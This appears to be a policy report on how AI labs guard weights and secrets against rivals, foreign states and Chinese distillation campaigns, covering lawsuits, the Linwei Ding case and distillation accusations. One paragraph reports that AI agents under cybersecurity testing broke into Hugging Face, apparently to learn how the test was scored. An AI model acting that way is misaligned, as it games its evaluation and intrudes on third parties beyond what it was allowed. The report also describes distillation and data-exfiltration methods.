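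xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, because xAI should have investigated sufficiently before suing. The new complaint, filed in March, concentrated on one former engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI alleged that while OpenAI was recruiting Li, he gave a presentation that disclosed reinforcement-learning and other late-stage training techniques behind its Grok 4 model. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* adds that xAI accused OpenAI of lagging behind in exactly these techniques. OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said that Li had never worked there and that it had never obtained any xAI trade secrets.

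Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend it. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* describes two problems with xAI's argument. The first concerned whether OpenAI's engineers knew the material was a trade secret. xAI relied on Li having shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but the engineers could have taken the word to refer to the recruitment process, or thought the material was sensitive without realising it was a trade secret. xAI offered no facts to rule out these innocent explanations.

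The second problem was that, even if Li had disclosed secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Lin held that acquiring a secret under the DTSA requires active conduct. A job candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets may be liable, but the company isn't liable merely for hearing them. Lin also wrote that a different ruling could expose employers to liability whenever they asked candidates about past work.

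xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July, and hours later OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued first and looked for evidence later.

xAI has done better in its separate suit against Li. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes that the court there issued a temporary restraining order after finding that xAI was likely to succeed on its trade-secret claim. That is a preliminary finding and doesn't establish that Li is liable. But the contrast between the two cases suggests that, when an employee changes jobs, the legal risk falls mainly on the employee. The new employer may face little risk as long as it doesn't encourage disclosure or use what it hears.

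Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, will test a claim that a company actively sought a competitor's secrets. The suit concerns plans for consumer devices and isn't between frontier labs, but the same law applies. According to Mondaq, Apple alleges that a former engineer, Chang Liu, kept a company laptop, exploited a login bug to reach shared folders after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple also alleges that OpenAI encouraged its employees to share information and components. OpenAI has responded that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. If Apple proves that OpenAI actively sought the information, OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that it only listened to what it was told.

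A lab that gets past this stage still has to prove its case. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, written after the February dismissal, addresses how xAI could ever have shown that a particular stolen file or method shaped anything inside an OpenAI model. A finished model doesn't include a list of the ideas used to build it. The use of stolen insights is probably harder to prove than the use of stolen weights, since a rival that ran a stolen model unchanged would have a copy of the file on its servers. Lawsuits can also take too long to be useful. xAI spent nine months in court without getting beyond its complaint, and some training techniques lose their lead over the field in less time than that.

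### Copying through ordinary access

A rival lab can also learn from a model by using it as a customer. Trade secret law is poorly suited to this kind of copying, because the provider sells the model's answers and the DTSA permits reverse engineering. Using a false identity to get access might count as misrepresentation, but that argument is harder to make against a lab that signs up under its own name. Labs therefore rely on terms of service that forbid customers from using a model to build a competing one, and on their ability to close accounts.

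In August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to its Claude models. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Two months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly trying to buy.

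Neither episode establishes that OpenAI distilled Claude. Testing a rival's model, using it to write software and training on its answers are different activities, but from outside, each can look like a large number of queries. The episodes show how quickly a lab can act against a domestic competitor when it knows whose account to close. The lab doesn't need a judge's permission, and it loses only that customer's payments.

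### Whether labs guard more against rivals

There are good reasons to expect a lab to take rivals more seriously than states. If a competitor copies a feature, customers may leave within months, and the lab loses sales. A state could secretly run a stolen model for years without its developer losing a single subscription. Much of what labs have visibly done also fits this view, since non-competes, lawsuits over departing staff and the closing of a competitor's account are all aimed at companies.

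DeepMind was willing to restrict publication, which its researchers valued, to keep ideas from its rivals. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report from April 2025 that the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, to prevent competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. They can't show that the rules caused departures, and current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for people leaving, including low morale and better offers elsewhere.

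The counterargument is that a lab can rely on the courts for much of its protection against domestic competitors. An executive who ordered a break-in at another American lab would risk prison, and the company could face a fine of three times the value of what it stole. Few executives would take that risk when they could hire someone from the other lab instead. In the worked example, a threat of this kind halved what the lab had to spend to keep the rival out.

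The prospect of a lawsuit can't deter a break-in that nobody at a company intended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No competitor had ordered the intrusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful about how it tests its systems.

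A lab may also benefit when employees can move fairly freely between competitors. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, because workers carried knowledge from firm to firm and each firm gained some secrets as it lost others. Anthropic does especially well out of this exchange, since it hires 22 people for each one it loses, according to Zeki's figures. It has less reason to want tighter restrictions on movement than DeepMind, whose ratio has fallen to about 2. A lab gets nothing comparable in return when a foreign intelligence service takes its secrets.

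Labs are probably better protected against domestic rivals than against foreign states, but much of that protection comes from contracts, courts and control over customer accounts. This is an inference from what labs do in public, because no lab publishes its security spending by adversary. If it is right, much of the protection does little against a foreign government, although internal limits on who can see what, such as OpenAI's compartments, hinder both kinds of adversary.

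## Foreign states: theft whose costs fall mostly on others

Contracts and lawsuits do little to stop a foreign intelligence service, so a lab has to rely on security to keep one out. How much the lab will spend on security depends partly on how much it would lose from a theft, and that loss could be small even if the theft did great harm to the lab's country.

### Why a theft by a state may cost a lab little

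A lab may never find out that a state has copied its secrets, and if it does, it may not tell anyone outside the company. In *Why Security Comes First*, a January 2025 blog post, Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until autumn 2024, points out that it is hard to penalise a company for a theft it hasn't noticed or made public.

The thief may also have no interest in the lab's customers. An intelligence service could use a stolen model to find flaws in other countries' software or to sort through intercepted messages, and the lab would go on selling as much as before. The lab also cannot expect to recover much in court. The law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thief, or whoever benefits from the theft, is overseas and beyond the reach of American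 courts.

When a foreign state steals a model, most of the harm falls outside the company. Brundage argues that a company pays most of the cost of good security, while the country or even the world suffers the harm from bad security. He concludes that companies will keep spending too little unless governments or the public press them hard. He also thinks companies have less incentive to invest in security than in safety, by which he means preventing accidents, though he admits he doesn't do the comparison justice. One reason he could be right is that customers see many of a model's accidents for themselves.

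Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired a few months earlier, made a stronger version of the argument in June 2024. In his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading labs treated security as an afterthought and measured themselves against ordinary start-ups. He called this a tragedy of the commons, meaning that each lab does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. If strong security slowed research by 10%, a lab that adopted it alone might fall behind its competitors. But Aschenbrenner argued that the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay, because keeping 90% of the progress as a national lead is better than keeping none.

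That comparison assumes that everything leaks without the measures and nothing leaks with them, but the argument can still hold under a weaker assumption. If half of the labs' advances leak today, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile for the country as long as it cuts the leaks to below about 44%. If only a tenth leak today, even perfect security would only make up for the slowdown. So the argument depends on how much foreign states are already getting, which nobody outside the labs and the intelligence services is in a good position to know. Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it isn't clear from the public record whether he was right.

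Aschenbrenner cites trading firms as proof that private companies can keep valuable secrets. People in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He concludes that labs could guard theirs much better. But a trading firm that loses its strategy to a competitor soon loses the profits too, whereas a lab could lose a training method to a foreign intelligence service without losing any income. The trading firms may show how well a company can guard its secrets when it would bear the whole loss.

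### The lab's own reasons to keep states out

Theft by a foreign state could also be expensive for the lab. A frontier lab may have spent billions of dollars on research and training, and its weights are the most valuable product of that spending. The lab still has the weights after someone copies them, so its loss is the income that the copy takes away, not the money already spent. That loss could be very large if the thief posted the weights online or passed them to companies that sold the model cheaply. The lab would lose those sales even if nobody knew where the model had come from. It would lose no sales if the thief kept the model for secret government work.

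Sabotage could also hurt the lab directly. Brundage counts tampering as a security failure alongside theft. A state that can access a lab's weights might be able to alter them, and the lab would then be selling a damaged model. This harm doesn't depend on publicity either.

The effect on the lab's valuation depends mostly on whether investors learn of the theft. They value a lab partly for its lead over others, and they might pay less for its shares if they knew that a foreign government had its best model. In a 2003 paper, Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou studied how stock markets reacted to newspaper reports of security breaches. They found a significant fall in share prices when the intruder had reached confidential data, but not for other breaches. The finding is old and doesn't concern AI labs, but it suggests that investors care about some kinds of theft when they hear about them.

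Customers, too, can lose trust only over a break-in they know about. They may care more about their own data than about the lab's weights, but an intruder who reaches one may well reach the other, and a lab can't always tell in advance which a state is after. A lab could lose government contracts even if the public never hears of the theft, because an intelligence agency might discover it before the lab does and tell the officials who decide on contracts.

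The other main reason is that founders and staff may care about what happens to their country. Those who do have a reason to keep a powerful model from a hostile government even if the theft would stay secret forever. Aschenbrenner doubted that this concern had much effect. He wrote that people at the labs agreed when he raised the subject, but put commercial interests first when they faced a hard choice. He is one former employee and an open critic, so his account can't establish how all the labs behave.

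The invented lab from the Gordon–Loeb example can illustrate how much these reasons might matter. In that example, a state theft caused a private loss of $500 million and a public loss of $50 billion. Suppose the theft costs the lab $100 million even if it stays secret and another $2 billion if it becomes public, which has a 20% chance of happening. The expected private loss is then $100 million + 0.2 × $2 billion, which is still $500 million. The table compares this lab with one that knows any theft will become public, and with one whose leaders also count a tenth of the harm to others.

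| Case | Loss the lab counts | Best spending | State's chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of publicity | 500 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Certain publicity | 2,100 | about 61 | 0.27 |
| 20% chance of publicity, and the lab counts a tenth of the harm to others | 5,450 | about 404 | 0.17 |

Making publicity certain barely slows the state, just as a larger private loss barely slowed it in the original example. Concern about harm to others has a much larger effect. The lab's leaders need to count only about 2.4% of that harm before the first dollar of security spending is worthwhile. These results depend on the invented numbers, and a lab with a great deal to lose from publicity would respond to it more.

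Publicity can also discourage a lab from improving its detection of thefts, because it would have to explain any theft it discovered to its board and investors. But a lab that doesn't look for thefts can't fix the vulnerabilities that allowed them, and a competitor might be the next to exploit those vulnerabilities.

### The record of stolen weights

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. Weights have leaked, though. In 2023, for example, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. The leak did not require a break-in by a state, because Meta had already trusted people outside the company with the file.

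The record had not changed much by the autumn of 2026. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, reports few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights, in contrast to the many complaints from OpenAI and Anthropic about Chinese companies distilling their models.

This silence is only weak evidence that states have failed. The public learns of a theft only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. Detection can take a long time. Aschenbrenner cites an average of seven years to detect a zero-day, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit and the software's maker doesn't know about. Disclosure is uncertain because American breach-notification laws mostly protect people whose personal data has been stolen, and model weights aren't personal data. The thief has no reason to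 disclose the theft either, since a state that keeps quiet can go on using both the model and its way into the lab's systems.

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and the public would learn of such a theft one time in ten, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 47%. If the public would learn of it nine times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 9%. One in ten seems closer to the truth for a theft by a capable intelligence service, although there are no good data on this.

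Silence doesn't show that states have succeeded, either. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying he assumed that China had penetrated every American AI lab and was downloading their research and code every night, but Andreessen gave no evidence in the passage. The distillation complaints are weak evidence against his assumption, at least for weights, because a company with a copy of Claude would have little need to collect millions of its answers. But a state might have the weights and not share them with its companies.

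### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

One intrusion took more than a year to become public. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The stolen material was algorithmic insights and not weights, because the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

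OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. According to the Times, they decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't regard the incident as a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The company didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

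The hacker's presumed identity therefore affected who learned of the theft. OpenAI might have reported it if its executives had believed a foreign government was responsible. But a private individual can sell what he has taken or secretly work for a government, and the details would be just as useful to whoever ended up with them. The other reason, that no customer information was involved, fits Brundage's argument well. Customers would have had a claim to be told if the hacker had taken their data, but the wider public had no similar claim over a theft of research. The episode doesn't prove that the executives were protecting OpenAI's reputation, because a company could honestly judge that a limited intrusion by one person wasn't worth announcing.

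Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the year before, arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and some of the leadership. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to some board members. He said that this angered the leadership, that he received a formal warning, and that a human resources employee told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, the company told him that it fired him instead of warning him again because of the memo.

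OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they hadn't led to his departure. She also said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including the 2023 intrusion, which it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined. He says the incident came after his memo, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they describe different incidents, which is possible. Without the memo or the personnel records, outsiders can't tell whose version is right, so the dispute is weak evidence about how OpenAI weighed the threat from states.

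### Linwei Ding and Google

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets for use abroad, an engineer used his ordinary access and did no hacking. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarises the original indictment from March 2024, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of a young Chinese technology company offered him the job of chief technology officer. Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* gives the salary as $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own AI company in China, Zhisuan, while still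 working for Google.

Ding took files about Google's computing infrastructure, but no model weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* describes more than 2,000 pages of these files. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

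#### How Google's controls performed

Google had the kind of protection a court would expect. The Department of Justice's indictment lists guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors and a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers out of the network. Prosecutors described these as "reasonable measures".

Ding got around them by copying material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. The indictment alleges that this kept the data loss prevention system from catching him. He also spent almost five months in China from October 2022, raising money for the company that had offered him a job.

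Google's investigators noticed an upload in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first one, but Dark Reading reports that Ding explained it away. He resigned on 26 December, and only a later investigation exposed the earlier uploads. Google then reviewed its camera footage and found, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the door on three days in December to make it look as though he was in the office when he was in China. Google says it quickly referred the case to the authorities.

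Aschenbrenner argued that Google caught Ding only because he did careless things, such as promoting his start-up in China while still a Google employee. The judge seems to have had a similar opinion of Ding's skill, describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professionally trained agent would probably have been more careful, so the thefts that end in a trial are likely to be the clumsier ones.

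The case also complicates the idea that labs guard well against rivals and badly against states, because an incentive to protect a secret doesn't guarantee effective protection. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. Google had a strong commercial reason to protect them, but one employee could still take them.

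#### From espionage to ordinary theft

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, alleging that he meant to benefit the Chinese government. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

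On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage charges and upheld the convictions for theft. His order, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes, held that the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023 that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure, but he applied in late 2023, months after most of the uploads.

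Prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* That article gives his fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing against his acquittal on the espionage charges.

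The sentence was still harsher than the standard range of zero to six months. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend heavily on the owner's financial loss, so the low range probably means prosecutors couldn't prove a large loss to Google. This fits the view that such a theft costs the company little, at least in ways a court can measure. The secrets may still have been worth a lot to a Chinese competitor.

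On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned the companies that it thought had benefited: Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used a law against trade secret theft that the United States had first enforced that February, according to Foley & Lardner. The State Department said that MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denied investing in it, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the sanctions severely harmed the legitimate rights of Chinese businesses, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

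Sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and restrict its banking, which might make foreign investors more careful about whom they back. But they came almost three years after Ding left Google, and they don't return the secrets or compensate Google. They would also have little effect on an intelligence service that never intended to do business in the United States.

### Questions from Congress

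On 30 April 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the letters asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, whether they can stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have policies for notifying the government when they detect a security threat. OpenAI's 2023 decision shows why the last question matters, since a lab that misjudges who attacked it may not inform the government.

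Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked for more specific information in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Alper reports that he requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and details of the companies' defences. Khanna wrote that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity. He also wrote that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so much on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

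The five companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Khanna's party is in the minority in the House, so he can't compel them to answer his letters. A lab that has caught intruders might also prefer to say nothing, because an honest list of attempts could alarm customers and investors. A lab with poor detection would have a shorter list and look safer. Even full answers would include only the attempts the companies noticed.

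## Copying by Chinese companies: a foreign threat to revenue

A Chinese AI company that copies a lab's model will probably take customers from the lab because it has its own products to sell, whereas a foreign intelligence service that steals the same model may never do so. The company is foreign and hard to sue, but the lab itself bears the losses, much as it would if a domestic competitor had copied the model.

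The losses come mainly from cheaper competing models. *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, notes that DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription, while OpenAI and Anthropic have invested billions of dollars and charge for their premium services. Several Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. A customer who finds a free model good enough may stop paying for an American one.

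The invented lab from the Gordon–Loeb example shows how this affects a security budget. Its domestic rival stood to gain $1 billion from a theft and risked $50 million per attempt, mostly in legal costs, so the lab could deter it by spending about $21 million. Suppose a foreign company could gain the same amount and security works equally well against it, but each attempt costs it only $10 million because a lawsuit is unlikely to succeed. To deter that company, the lab would have to reduce its chance of success to about 0.01, which would cost about $181 million. The lab would still have good reason to spend that much, because a theft would cost it $2 billion.

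Distillation is relatively cheap to attempt. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "transfer stations", businesses that resell access to American models to customers in China. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses.

A copier can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model remove errors from other training data or grade the work of the model being trained. Copiers particularly want the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, so many American labs hide it from customers.

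### What the labs have reported

The dispute began in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed competitive with OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost roughly $6 million to train. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recounts that Microsoft's security researchers had already seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's developer interface in 2024. Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft both claimed that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

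OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026. It claimed that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, according to The News. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek's staff had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI said the copying had become more sophisticated over the previous year despite its attempts to stop it.

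Anthropic published its first accusations 11 days later, with separate counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). In September, Anthropic gave higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the count for Alibaba and reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs in all. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*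 (2026) give the counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek.

OpenAI published the last of these disclosures, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. It describes attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the attempts peaked on 24 and 25 July and that OpenAI had stopped them by 28 July.

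| Accusation | Company accused | Exchanges or requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | about 24,000 for all three February cases |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | see above |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | see above |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | over 3,500 |
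| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12 million in 14 days in July | – |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | 16,000 | over 4,000 |

OpenAI's figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because it covers only requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. OpenAI said that those requests hadn't necessarily succeeded.

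Some of the traffic in the September report came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' answers, and kept them for training. One of these questions came from a user Anthropic judged to be probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who had asked Moonshot's Kimi chatbot whether a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. A government directing the operation would presumably not have wanted that question to reach an American company, so Moonshot may well have been acting for its own commercial reasons.

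### What the US government has alleged

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, "principally based in China", of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that he described tens of thousands of proxy accounts but named no Chinese models. He accepted that distillation is often legitimate. According to ASIS International's account of the memo, he said distillation could let foreign companies offer much cheaper products that seem to match American ones "on select benchmarks".

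In July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). Moonshot had released K3 as an open-weight model six days earlier, and even sceptics thought it was close to the best publicly available models of early 2026.

The most specific government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which are America's signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They call DeepSeek's quoted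 training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation.

At least one detail in the advisory is hard to follow. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies might mean later versions of V3, but the dates would still be wrong.

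### How firm the accusations are

The labs' evidence is strongest for claims about activity on their own systems. Anthropic can count requests and see that thousands of accounts share a payment method or a prompt and are all used to get the same kind of answer. Outsiders largely have to trust the counts, because the logs also contain customers' private data.

Connecting the accounts to a company takes more judgement. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its February attributions, which relied on network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In September, OpenAI linked a core group of the operators to Moonshot but wasn't sure whether everyone involved belonged to a single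 operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

The role of the Chinese state is even less certain. The three agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. CNAS cites a congressional finding that major transfer stations send traffic over networks run by state-linked telecom companies, which must cooperate with China's security services. The state may therefore be able to read that traffic, regardless of who pays for the answers.

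DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory the day after it came out. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. The American agencies also accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but they object to false accounts and broken terms of use, which the ministry's point about neutrality does not address.

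### OpenAI's tightening in 2025

OpenAI made the best-documented change to a lab's own security during this dispute. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had overhauled its protections against espionage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a summary of that story, says OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek's January release. A person close to the security team told the newspaper that the episode had led OpenAI to be "much more rigorous".

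According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI let employees work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice it called "information tenting". The company also introduced biometric entry checks, tightened access to its data centres, and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. It vetted staff more strictly and hired more security specialists.

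Hardly any of these measures would stop distillation. Fingerprint readers don't block copying through a customer account, and OpenAI can't take a model offline while selling access to it. Offline systems protect model weights, and restricted projects protect algorithmic insights. OpenAI also added measures against distillation, but it seems odd that a company would tighten its internal security because it suspected copying through customer accounts.

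A commercial motive could explain it. If OpenAI believed its own accusation, R1 had shown that a Chinese company could quickly turn American work into a popular and much cheaper product. That company or a similar one could presumably do even more with stolen weights or a stolen training method. OpenAI's private loss from such thefts would then have been larger than it had assumed, even though DeepSeek had allegedly stolen neither. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a higher expected loss can justify spending more on guarding every route to that loss.

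There are other explanations. The security team may have wanted these measures for some time and found it easier to get them approved during the alarm over DeepSeek. American officials had also warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them.

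OpenAI had already used tenting on the project that became o1 before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't be the reason the practice exists. But a lab worried only about intelligence services would have had less reason to speed up its security work when a competitor launched a product, unless its leaders took the launch as a sign of how close China was to catching up. The acceleration is therefore some evidence that threats to revenue affect security spending. The evidence isn't strong, because the reports of the acceleration come from anonymous sources and OpenAI disputes that any one event caused it.

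### Defences that cost sales

Distillers pay for at least some of their access, so a lab that shuts them out loses that revenue. The sums are probably small. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic alleged in February came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. Exame gives the price of output from Anthropic's later Fable model as $50 per million tokens. If every token were charged at that price, 400 billion would have brought in only $20 million. The distillers may have paid much less, since the American agencies say they buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. CNAS concludes that a lab loses more by helping a competitor than it earns from these sales.

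The bigger drawback of the defences is their effect on honest customers. The American agencies recommend stronger identity checks, which slow down account opening and may put off customers who value their privacy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the signs of distillation that the agencies tell labs to look for, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. A small software company that leaves AI agents working overnight could show both signs.

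Because distillers are rare, even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of other accounts, only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. The lab could check the flagged accounts by hand, but it would investigate about 11 innocent customers for every distiller it found.

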